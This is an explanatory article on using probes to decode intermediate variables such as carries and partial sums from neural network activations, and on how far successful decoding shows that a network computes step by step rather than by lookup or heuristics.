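# Decoding intermediate variables as evidence that a neural network computes step by step

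## Procedures, lookup tables and probes

A neural network is a program that computes with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the program on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Engineers choose the examples and the training method, but they do not write the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an answer, and often nobody knows what those steps are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them from the network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys their methods.

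A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the numbers inside a network as it runs. Researchers have used probes to look for carried ones in networks that add, board positions in networks that play games, and search frontiers (the places a search has reached but not yet explored further) in networks that find paths. A person solving one of these problems step by step would keep track of the same quantities, so finding them may be evidence that the network also works step by step instead of recalling answers. How strong that evidence is depends on the details of the case.

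### One sum, three ways to get it

Take 347 + 253 = 600.

A network could add numbers using a lookup table, which stores the answer for each input, with no intermediate steps. The entry for 347 and 253 would contain only their sum, 600. Such a table grows quickly with the length of the numbers: covering every pair from 0 to 999 takes a million entries, and allowing one more digit in each number takes a hundred million.

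A network could instead hold a collection of heuristics, simple rules that each apply to some of the inputs and raise or lower the score of some answers. In addition, for example, numbers ending in 7 and 3 give an answer ending in 0, and a number near 350 plus a number near 250 gives an answer between 550 and 650. Together these two rules leave eleven candidates, the multiples of 10 from 550 to 650. If two more rules limit the answer to 520 to 605 and 595 to 700, only 600 fits all four. No rule depends on the result of another, so they can all run at once. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found neurons of roughly this sort in language models, including one that favours answers from 150 to 180 on problems like 226 − 68.

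Or the network could carry out a procedure, a rule that reaches the answer through a sequence of simpler steps, each using the results of earlier ones. For addition the obvious candidate is the method children learn at school. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, boils it down to two tasks: adding the digits in the same position, and carrying a one where necessary. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Write *a* and *b* for the two digits in a column and *c* for the carry coming into it, with c₀ = 0. Then for each column *i*:

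- partial sum: tᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ
- answer digit: rᵢ = the remainder when tᵢ is divided by 10
- next carry: cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if tᵢ is 10 or more, otherwise 0

For 347 + 253 that gives:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Partial sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 and 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The carry bits and the partial sums are the intermediate variables of this procedure: values it works out on the way to the answer that are neither the input nor the output. (In the hundreds column the partial sum happens to equal the answer digit, because nothing carries out of it.)

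In 253 + 347, the tens digits add up to 9, so that column produces a carry only if it receives one from the units. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) treats this as the case that makes addition hard, because a carry can then run through several columns in a row. Changing 253 to 252 removes both carries and changes every digit of the answer, from 600 to 599. Anything that adds column by column therefore has to work out the units before it can determine the hundreds.

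A procedure, a lookup table and a set of heuristics can all give the answer 600, but they differ on sums that were not in the training data. Column addition needs only 200 small facts (ten digits, times ten digits, times two values of the incoming carry) to add numbers of any length. Those facts form a lookup table, so a procedure can contain tables. It is still a procedure because each step uses the result of the one before. A table of whole sums is useless for any pair it lacks. Heuristics work on new cases within their ranges and are unreliable outside them.

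If a network trains on a tenth of the million sums and then gets the other nine tenths right, it can't be relying only on a table of its training sums. It could still be using heuristics, because a rule about last digits applies to new pairs as well as old ones. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) makes the general point that accuracy alone does not distinguish multi-step computation from shortcuts. Telling them apart requires examining the network's internals.

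### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. Researchers also train tiny transformers from scratch on a single task, such as addition, because small networks are easier to analyze.

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) explains that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has single tokens for whole numbers, so it reads "347 + 253 =" as four tokens. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits and read it as eight. Each run of a model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary being the next one, so an answer takes one run per token. Llama 3 therefore has to work out the carries and produce 600 in a single run. A digit-by-digit model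 has three runs, but the extra runs are of limited help because it writes the 6 first, and the 6 depends on both carries.

At each token's position the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. The vector starts out encoding little more than the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in that model), and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), minus some detail:

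hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

Here hˡ is the vector after layer *l*, and aˡ and fˡ are the outputs of the layer's two parts. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so whatever layer 7 adds is still available at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

The aˡ term comes from attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The vector at "=" starts with no information about 347 or 253, and only attention can bring it there.

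The fˡ term comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are the layer's neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Roughly speaking, the MLP combines information that attention has gathered from other positions. Once the 7 and the 3 have both reached the "=" position, an MLP there can compute whether they make ten.

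After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token and the scores into probabilities.

A network's activations at one layer and position are the numbers it holds there while processing an input. Anyone with a copy of the network can record them, but they come without labels. When a network adds two numbers, for example, there may be 4,096 activations at a given layer and position, and the carry from the units column, if it is there at all, may be spread thinly over hundreds of them.

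### Training a probe

Probes address this problem. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted small classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks while keeping the networks' own weights fixed. They compared these probes to thermometers, because a probe takes readings at many places without affecting what it measures.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the units carry is present at the "=" position after layer 12. The recipe goes like this:

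1. Run the network on several thousand different sums and record the activations *h* at that layer and position each time.
2. For each sum, compute the true value *v* of the variable by ordinary arithmetic: 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more, 0 if not. The researcher supplies this value. It does not come from the network.
3. Fit a weight matrix *W* and an offset *b* so that *Wh* + *b* predicts *v* as well as possible.
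4. Score the predictions on sums that played no part in step 3.

A probe of this form is called a linear probe because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. For a yes-or-no variable like the carry, *W* is a single row, and the probe predicts 1 when the sum is above zero. For a variable with several possible values, *W* has one row per value, and the probe predicts the value with the highest sum. For a quantity such as the size of a number, the sum is itself the estimate. Some researchers use more flexible probes, with a nonlinear layer in the middle.

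Liang and Pan describe such an experiment in unusual detail. Their task starts with s₁ = x₁, and each later value sₜ is the remainder when sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 is divided by 50. Inputs of 7, 9 and 3 give s₁ = 7, s₂ = 14 (the remainder of 64) and s₃ = 43, so 14 is the intermediate variable and 43 is the answer. The network is a three-layer transformer with activations of 256 numbers, and it takes six extra hidden steps between reading the inputs and giving its answer. Liang and Pan ran it on about 5,000 test examples and kept only those it got right, so that the probes would describe successful computation. They used 64% of these examples to fit each probe, 16% to choose the best version from its training and 20% for the final score. Each probe was a matrix of 50 rows (one per possible value) by 256 columns.

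They then repeated this for every variable, at every position and at four depths, to map where each value can be read off. For seven inputs, this took 896 probes. On the three-input version, the intermediate value was decodable almost perfectly through the six hidden steps. The last input was mostly not decodable at those steps but became decodable again just before the answer. As in the recipe, "decodable" means only that a probe can predict the variable from the activations on inputs outside its training set.

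### Reading the score

Probes need to be tested on fresh inputs because they can fit noise in their training data. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, fitted probes with 4,096 weights to 4,500 examples. At that ratio, a least-squares fit to pure noise would explain about nine tenths of the variation in its training data, so only their 500 held-out examples could show whether a probe had found a real pattern.

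For variables with a handful of values the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out inputs on which the probe is right. For quantities it is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where v̂ is the probe's estimate and v̄ the average of the true values. Perfect estimates give 1. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and anything worse than that goes negative. Chowdhury and colleagues gave the model number sequences whose step sizes repeat, and probed for the step between two neighbouring numbers. R² climbed above 0.8 after the seventh layer. When they tried to predict the same step from activations at a later, unrelated position, it fell below zero.

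R² can make a probe look more accurate than it is. The sum of two random digits has a variance of 16.5, so a probe that misses by exactly one on every input still gets an R² of about 0.94. That error may be acceptable for estimating the rough size of a number, but it is too large for determining whether to carry, which requires telling 9 from 10.

A probe's accuracy can only be interpreted against a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review of the method, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high depends on how well one could do with no information, by always guessing the most common value. Of the hundred possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so always predicting no carry is right 55% of the time. For the carry into the hundreds column, which also depends on the units, the same guess is right 50.5% of the time. The partial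 sum of the units column can take 19 values, but chance is 10% because 9 is the most common sum and comes from ten of the hundred pairs. In Liang and Pan's task, chance is about 2%.

Some probe scores are little better than guessing. Baeumel and colleagues trained small networks to write sums one digit at a time, units first, and probed for the answer's digits at the "=" sign. The probes found the units digit, but for the tens digit the final-layer probes scored 0.11 in one version of the network and 0.12 in another, compared with 0.10 for guessing. They caution that a failed probe shows only that the digit was not accessible to that kind of probe, and it could still be present in some other form.

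How accurately a probe decodes a variable depends on the inputs as well as the network. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed the language model Mistral-7B for the size of the numbers in its input text. R² was above 0.998 on sentences written to a fixed template, but 0.51 on real scientific papers with the same model and kind of probe.

Suppose a probe for the units carry in thousands of sums such as 347 + 253 scores 99% on held-out inputs, against a baseline of 55%. The carry is decodable, but the score alone doesn't show how the network gets its answer, though Belinkov notes that researchers have sometimes read good scores that way. The activations may contain the 7 and the 3, and the probe may be doing the adding. Or the activations may contain the carry, but the rest of the network may not use it. To test for this, researchers also change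 activations in the middle of a run and see how the answer changes. The same limits apply to probes of networks that play board games or find paths.

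## The argument from a decoded variable to a procedure

When a probe reads the units carry from a network with 99% accuracy, researchers often conclude something about how the network adds. The reasoning, for some procedure A such as column addition, goes like this:

1. A network that runs A holds A's intermediate values at some layer and position.
2. A simple probe can read the values a network holds.
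3. A probe does read one of A's intermediate values, on fresh inputs and well above the baseline.
4. If the network used a lookup table, a probe would probably fail to read that value.

So the network probably runs A.

Neuroscientists reason in much the same way about brain scans. They rely on what Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the decoder's dictum, the idea that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents. The paper argues that the dictum is false. The version for artificial networks is more careful because it states what should happen if the conclusion is wrong, but each of its premises can still fail.

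### How each premise can fail

Premise 1 assumes that a network solving a problem step by step will use the steps the researcher has in mind. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the final order of a few objects after a long series of reshuffles. The obvious method applies the reshuffles one at a time, and its intermediate values are the order after one reshuffle, after two, and so on. A network can also combine the reshuffles with each other first. Eight reshuffles make four pairs, the pairs make two groups of four, and those make the whole, which takes three rounds instead of seven. This method never computes the order after the fifth reshuffle. Li, Guo and Andreas found signs of this merging in their networks and no evidence of the one-at-a-time method. Someone who probed for the order after five reshuffles, at the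 position where the network works out the final order, could easily find nothing and wrongly conclude that the network had no procedure.

Addition can also be done with different intermediate variables. For 347 + 253, a network could hold the sum of the units digits, 10, and never compute a separate carry bit, because that sum already determines whether to carry.

Premise 2 fails when a network holds a value in a form that a simple probe can't read. The reshuffling experiments include an example. Every order of the objects has a parity, even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes to reach it. In some of the networks, a linear probe could identify the order in the later layers, but no linear probe at any layer could identify its parity, although the order determines the parity. This would happen if, for example, the network represented the six possible orders of three objects as the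 corners of a hexagon, with even and odd alternating. A straight line can separate any one corner from the rest, but not the three even corners from the three odd ones.

The experiment directly tests only premise 3. That premise can still hold for too narrow a range of inputs. For example, Yuchi, Du and Eisner's probe for the size of numbers worked well only on template sentences.

Premise 4 is usually the hardest to defend. A network that looks up whole sums still has to take in the two numbers, and by its last layers it also has the answer. Adding the two units digits, subtracting the units digit of the answer, and dividing by ten gives the units carry. For 347 + 253, that is (7 + 3 − 0) / 10 = 1. The carry is therefore a weighted sum of the digits, so a linear probe could find it in a network that never computes it. A similar problem arises with brain data. In a simulation described in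 *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. The systematic mapping between the two formats was enough for decoding to succeed.

### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a successful probe should change someone's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(decoded | A) / P(decoded | table)

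Here the odds are the probability that the network runs A divided by the probability that it uses a table, and P(decoded | A) is the probability that the probe succeeds if the network runs A.

Suppose someone initially considers A and a table equally likely. If a probe would succeed 95% of the time with A and 5% of the time with a table, the ratio is 19, and a success raises the probability of A from 50% to 95%. If the probe would instead succeed 80% of the time with a table, the ratio is about 1.2, and a success raises the probability only to 54%. The probe's accuracy could be 99% in both cases, because accuracy is measured only on the network being probed, while the ratio also depends on what the probe would have found in a network that worked differently.

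The units carry is therefore a poor choice of variable. The intermediate value in Liang and Pan's task is a better one, because computing it takes a multiplication and a remainder, which a weighted sum can't do if the activations hold the two inputs separately. The probe would probably fail on a network that went straight from inputs to answers.

The formula also compares only two explanations at a time. If the network does well on sums it has never seen, a table is already an unlikely explanation before anyone trains a probe. The plausible alternatives are then heuristics or a different procedure, and a ratio of 19 against a table gives no evidence about either.

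A failed probe is some evidence against A, but much weaker evidence than a successful probe is in its favour. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken low scores to mean that a network does not represent a property, or does not represent it in a usable form. That would be a strong inference if a network running A almost always passed the probe. But to pass, the network has to hold the variable the researcher chose, and in a readable form. Suppose it has an 80% chance of holding the variable and, if it does, a 75% chance of holding it in a readable form. Then P(decoded | A) is 0.6. If a network using a table has a 5% chance of passing, a success multiplies the odds on A by 12, which raises an even chance to 92%. A failure multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers an even chance to 30%.

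### Two ways to work out a nested sum

Researchers rarely know any of these probabilities. They can avoid part of the problem by writing down two procedures for the same task and probing for the intermediate values of both. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) did this early on in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, which was their name for probes, and gave a longer account in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017).

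The task was to work out sums and differences with brackets, such as five minus ((two minus three) plus seven), using numbers from −10 to 10. The network was a gated recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It read each number, operator and bracket as a separate word, and after each word it updated a list of only 15 numbers, called the hidden state. At the end, a linear layer turned the hidden state into the answer. The training data had 3,000 expressions for each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers), and the tests went up to nine numbers. Most of the 20 networks trained this way did well on new expressions, with errors that grew slowly with length. The probing used the best of these networks.

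There are two natural ways to do such a sum while reading from left to right. The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, it sets aside the value so far and starts again from zero, and when the bracket closes, it combines the bracket's result with the value it set aside. The cumulative procedure keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears, so it has to track whether the minus signs so far mean that the next number should be added or subtracted.

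In the example, both procedures hold 5 after "five". At "two", the recursive procedure sets the 5 aside and holds 2, while the cumulative procedure subtracts 2 from 5 and holds 3. At "three", the recursive procedure subtracts 3 from 2 to get −1. The cumulative procedure adds 3 to get 6, because subtracting (2 − 3) is the same as subtracting 2 and adding 3.

| Word just read | Recursive procedure | Cumulative procedure |
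|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 3 |
| three | −1 | 6 |
| seven | 6 | −1 |
| last closing bracket | −1 | −1 |

Both get −1 in the end, so the answer cannot reveal which procedure produced it. The values along the way can.

Hupkes and colleagues trained two linear probes to predict the recursive value and the cumulative value after every word from the 15 numbers of the hidden state. They chose linear probes so that the probes would read the values without computing them. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values was 0.95 for the cumulative value and 0.52 for the recursive one. They trained a third probe to predict whether the next number should be added or subtracted, which the cumulative procedure also has to track. It was right 98% to 100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% of the time on those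 with nine. They concluded that the network was unlikely to be using the recursive procedure and that it followed something roughly like the cumulative one.

The fit is only rough because two results don't match the cumulative procedure. The first is that the probe for the cumulative value did very well on left-branching expressions, such as ((5 − 2) − 3) − 7, and poorly on right-branching ones, such as 5 − (2 − (3 − 7)). The 2016 paper called this consistent with the difficulty of remembering more things at once. The later paper called it inconsistent with the cumulative procedure, which is the better reading. The procedure has to remember something at each opening bracket only so that it can treat the numbers after the closing bracket correctly. In a right-branching expression, all the brackets close after the last number, so the memory is never needed.

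The success on left-branching expressions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the recursive and cumulative procedures hold the same value after every word of these expressions. A network that ignored brackets and just applied the latest operator to the next number would hold that value too, though the probe for adding or subtracting gives some reason to doubt that this network did so. The cumulative probe had trouble with the expressions that do distinguish the two procedures. Part of that trouble may come from the network, which made much larger errors on right-branching expressions. If the network's running total was wrong, a probe that read it correctly would still miss the true value.

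The other mismatch is in the probe's word-by-word estimates. A cumulative total should jump when the network reads a number and stay constant when it reads a bracket or an operator, but the estimates changed smoothly at every word. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema suggested that a version of the procedure that takes in each number gradually would fit better.

### What a rival variable adds

The recursive and cumulative procedures agree at the start and end of every expression and for some stretches in between, so a network that held only the cumulative total would still give the recursive probe a positive correlation. The cumulative probe's correlation of 0.95 makes this the more likely explanation for the recursive probe's 0.52. Without the cumulative probe, the 0.52 could easily have been reported as partial evidence for the recursive procedure. Probing only for the cumulative value would also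 have been insufficient, because it would not have shown whether the recursive value scored just as high.

Comparing the two scores also removes some of the usual doubts. Both probes had the same form and read the same 15 numbers on the same expressions, so an easy test set or an overly powerful probe would probably have raised both scores.

Henson (2006) draws a similar distinction for brain imaging. Reverse inference infers a mental process from activity in a brain region, while forward inference uses different patterns of activity to decide between competing theories. But *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* points out that both theories may be wrong, and this limit applies to probes too. The smooth estimates in the nested sums suggest that neither procedure was quite right there.

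Testing more candidate procedures reduces that risk. Li and colleagues predicted how probe scores should change with depth under each of four procedures for the reshuffling task. If a network applied one reshuffle per layer, the share of orders a probe could read should rise linearly with depth. If it merged groups of reshuffles, the share should double with each layer. A third procedure would finish within a fixed number of layers, however long the series. The fourth would work out early on whether the final order was even or odd and get the rest by merging. Some of the trained networks matched the merging pattern and others the even-or-odd one, sometimes when the only difference was the order of the training data. Activation patching, which replaces some activations with ones from another input, sorted the networks in the same way. Even so, Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary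 but not sufficient signs of each procedure, since something nobody had thought of could also produce them.

Comparing rival variables also doesn't help when the probe can decode all of them well. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied the language model Qwen-3-1.7B as it predicted the next symbol in sequences from a random process with hidden states. One candidate was a simple rule that uses only the latest symbol and what has usually followed it. The rule's predictions were easy to decode both in a setting where the latest symbol is nearly all a good predictor needs and in one where a good predictor has to combine evidence from many symbols. Changing the decoded quantity inside the network steered its output in the first setting but had almost no effect in the second. Based on probe scores alone, the rule would have looked equally plausible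 in both.

### Probing for the steps of a regression

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, also started from written-out procedures, this time for linear regression. Their transformer received pairs of inputs **x** and outputs *y*. Within each problem, *y* was the same weighted sum of the entries of **x**, and the transformer had to predict *y* for a new **x** without being given the weights.

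The standard way to recover the weights is least squares. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix *X* and the outputs in a column *Y*, it has two main ingredients:

- the moment vector, XᵀY, which multiplies each input by its output and adds up the results
- the weights, w = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

For instance, if (1, 1) goes with 5 and (1, 2) goes with 8, the moment vector is 5 · (1, 1) + 8 · (1, 2) = (13, 21), and the formula gives the weights 2 and 3. These weights fit both pairs because 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 2 · 3 = 8.

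Akyürek and colleagues first compared the network's predictions with those of several textbook methods, including least squares, a single step of gradient descent, and a nearest-neighbour rule that averages the outputs of the three most similar examples. The nearest-neighbour rule is the closest of these to a lookup table. For almost any number of examples, the network's predictions were very close to those of least squares and much further from those of the other methods. Smaller networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, a variant of least squares that favours small weights. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close.

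Probes could not decode the moment vector or the weights at the input layer. The moment vector became decodable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, which is the order in which the formula uses them. A probe with a nonlinear layer decoded both better than a linear one, so linear probes alone would have underestimated how much information was there. However, a more flexible probe is also more likely to be computing part of the quantity itself.

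These probes are better at ruling out the nearest-neighbour rule than at choosing among the regression methods. The exact formula and gradient descent both use the moment vector XᵀY, since the first step of gradient descent from zero weights gives a multiple of it. Only the comparison of predictions distinguishes these two methods.

Akyürek and colleagues also tried to estimate how well the probes would do on a network that had no reason to compute these quantities. They trained a second transformer on problems where every weight was always 1, so that it had nothing to infer from the examples, and then probed it in the same way on ordinary problems with random weights. The probes did much worse. This is a direct attempt to measure the denominator of the odds ratio, and the result favours the view that the first network was doing some form of regression. It is not conclusive, though, because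 the second network could predict every *y* from **x** alone and so may have discarded the earlier outputs. Without those outputs, no probe could have recovered the weights, however much computation the probe did itself.

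## When the probe computes the variable itself

Akyürek and colleagues trained their second network because a probe can calculate the variable on its own if the activations hold the inputs. This objection applies to only some variables, and for addition a little algebra is enough to tell which.

### Carries and partial sums

As before, the units column is column 0, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two digits in column *i*. To find the carry into column *k*, cut off everything from column *k* upwards and add the two shorter numbers that remain. Each is less than 10ᵏ, so their total is less than 2 · 10ᵏ. If the total reaches 10ᵏ, a single 1 passes into column *k*, and otherwise nothing does. So, summing over the columns *i* below *k*:

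cₖ = 1 exactly when Σ 10ⁱ(aᵢ + bᵢ) ≥ 10ᵏ

For 47 + 53, the carry into the tens column is c₁ = 1 because 7 + 3 reaches 10, and the carry into the hundreds column is c₂ = 1 because 10 · (4 + 5) + (7 + 3) reaches 100. For 47 + 52, these totals are 9 and 99, so both carries are 0.

The school method needs c₁ to get c₂, but the formula gives c₂ directly. The formula is a weighted sum with a threshold, which is what a linear probe computes. Suppose the activations store only the four digits of the two numbers being added. A probe with a weight of 10 on each tens digit, a weight of 1 on each units digit and an offset of −99.5 returns 0.5 for 47 + 53 and −0.5 for 47 + 52. The sign of its output gives the correct c₂ for every pair of two-digit numbers.

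The activations might have a separate entry for each possible value of a digit, rather than storing the digit as a quantity. For example, if one entry equals 1 when the first number's tens digit is 4, the probe can put a weight of 40 on that entry.

On random sums, a probe can score well with even less information. The tens digits determine the carry into the hundreds unless they add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A probe that reads only the tens digits, and guesses "no carry" when they add up to 9, is right 95.5% of the time. For carries further to the left, reading the two nearest columns is enough for about 99.5% accuracy.

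A column's partial sum, including the carry into it, is just as easy for a probe to compute, because it is also a weighted sum of digits, rounded down. For the tens column of 47 + 53 it is 100 / 10 = 10, and for 47 + 52 it is 9.9, which rounds down to 9. A probe with one row per value can do the rounding, because training can set the point where the score for 10 overtakes the score for 9. A running total of a list of numbers is also a weighted sum, with every weight equal to 1.

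### Answer digits

The answer digit is different. Take the units column, where no carry comes in. When the activations store the two digits separately, each score a linear probe calculates is one number that depends on *a* plus another that depends on *b*. Let D(a, b) be the score for "the answer ends in 0" minus the score for "the answer ends in 5". It is also a number that depends on *a* plus one that depends on *b*, so:

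D(0, 0) + D(5, 5) = D(0, 5) + D(5, 0)

If the probe were right about all four sums, the left side would be positive, because 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 both end in 0, and the right side would be negative, because 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 both end in 5. The probe must therefore get at least one sum wrong.

The same thing happens for any two digits below 5. Adding 5 to one of them changes the answer digit, and adding 5 to both changes it back. The hundred pairs of digits fall into 25 such groups of four. A linear probe on separately stored digits makes at least one mistake in each group, so it can be right on at most 75% of the pairs.

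This limit applies only to linear probes. A probe with three hidden neurons can compute the answer digit from the sum *t* of the two digits. The first neuron outputs *t*. The second outputs *t* − 9 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the third does the same with *t* − 10. The second output minus the third is the carry, and subtracting ten times the carry from *t* gives the answer digit.

| Variable | How it follows from the inputs | Linear probe on separately stored inputs |
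|---|---|---|
| Any carry | Weighted sum with a threshold | Can compute it exactly |
| Partial sum of a column | Weighted sum, rounded down | Can compute it exactly |
| Running total of a plain list | Weighted sum | Can compute it exactly |
| Units digit of the answer | Remainder of a sum | Right at most 75% of the time |
| Running total across different bracket patterns | Each number times a sign that the brackets determine | Can't compute it |
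| Intermediate value in Liang and Pan's task | Remainder of a product | Can't compute it |

A linear probe can decode the first three variables from any network that keeps the digits in readable form, so its success shows only that the probe can compute them from the digits. For a linear probe to decode the last three, the network must have already combined the inputs in some way. A more flexible probe may be able to compute even those three itself.

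### Information that is always there

A broader form of the objection covers every variable and every probe. Information theory measures how much the activations *h* reveal about a variable *v* by their mutual information:

I(v; h) = H(v) − H(v | h)

The entropy H(v) is the uncertainty about *v* in bits, and H(v | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *h*. The units carry is 1 in 45% of sums, so its entropy is 0.99 bits. Processing the input *x* can lose information about *v* but never add any, so I(v; f(x)) ≤ I(v; x) for any function *f*.

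Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to language models. They assume that two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations, which is plausible because activations are long lists of real numbers. The input is then also a function of the activations, so the inequality holds in both directions and I(v; h) = I(v; x), meaning the activations contain exactly as much information about the variable as the input does.

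The digits of the two numbers determine every carry and every answer digit. Once both numbers have reached a position in the network, the activations there normally contain all 0.99 bits of information about the units carry. This is true whether the network adds column by column, looks up answers in a table or has random weights. The presence of this information is therefore no evidence about the network's method.

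Networks can still differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and leave its definition to later work. They point out that counting a probe's layers doesn't measure it, because one hidden layer with enough neurons can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs. They also conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. That is good advice for measuring information, but it doesn't help determine whether a network adds in steps, because the mutual information is known before anyone trains a probe.

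A formula from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, makes the problem clearer. A probe's average loss (its penalty for giving low probability to the true value) splits into three parts:

loss = H(v) − I(v; h) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities *q* are from the true ones *p*. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. For a carry, the first two terms cancel, so the loss equals the last term. That term depends on how good the probe is and on how conveniently the network has arranged the information, and most of the remedies try to separate these two factors.

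### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, with 45 possible tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it for every occurrence of that word. These tags have no connection to grammar, so a probe can only learn them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

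selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one is much better at memorising, so its accuracy on those tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang suggest comparing them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

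Selectivity has a serious weakness for arithmetic because it measures a probe's ability to memorise, not to calculate. A control task for the units carry could assign a random 0 or 1 to each of the hundred digit pairs. A linear probe on separately stored digits has only 19 independent parameters, ten for each digit minus one that is redundant, so it would do badly on these random labels. It would predict the real carry perfectly, so its selectivity would be high even though it was doing the addition itself.

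Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. They note that its ideal solution is a pure memoriser, which looks up the word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, and they see no good reason to do that, because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

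Accuracy on the control task also depends on the network being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) ran the task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If accuracy on the random tags depended only on the probe, it would have been the same for both networks. Instead, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 49% on the trained model to 36% on the random one, and the accuracy of a probe with hidden layers fell from 70% to 46%. The paper also tested a method without a separate classifier, which places learned vectors before the text and has GPT-2 itself output the tag. This method did worst of the three on the control task, with the lowest selectivity on the trained model, but best on the random-model control, where it was the least able to learn the real tags and barely beat always guessing the most common one.

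### Counting the bits

A probe's accuracy with the full training set doesn't show how hard that accuracy was to reach. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also measures this effort. In its setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps because predictable labels take fewer bits to send. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes a whole bit.

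The receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so the cost has to include the probe itself. The online code does this indirectly. The sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels without any model, which costs log₂K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the data runs out:

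L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | its activations)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the data up to the end of block *i*. A probe that catches on after a few examples makes the later blocks cheap. A second version, the variational code, pays for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activations)]

In this formula, α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to send.

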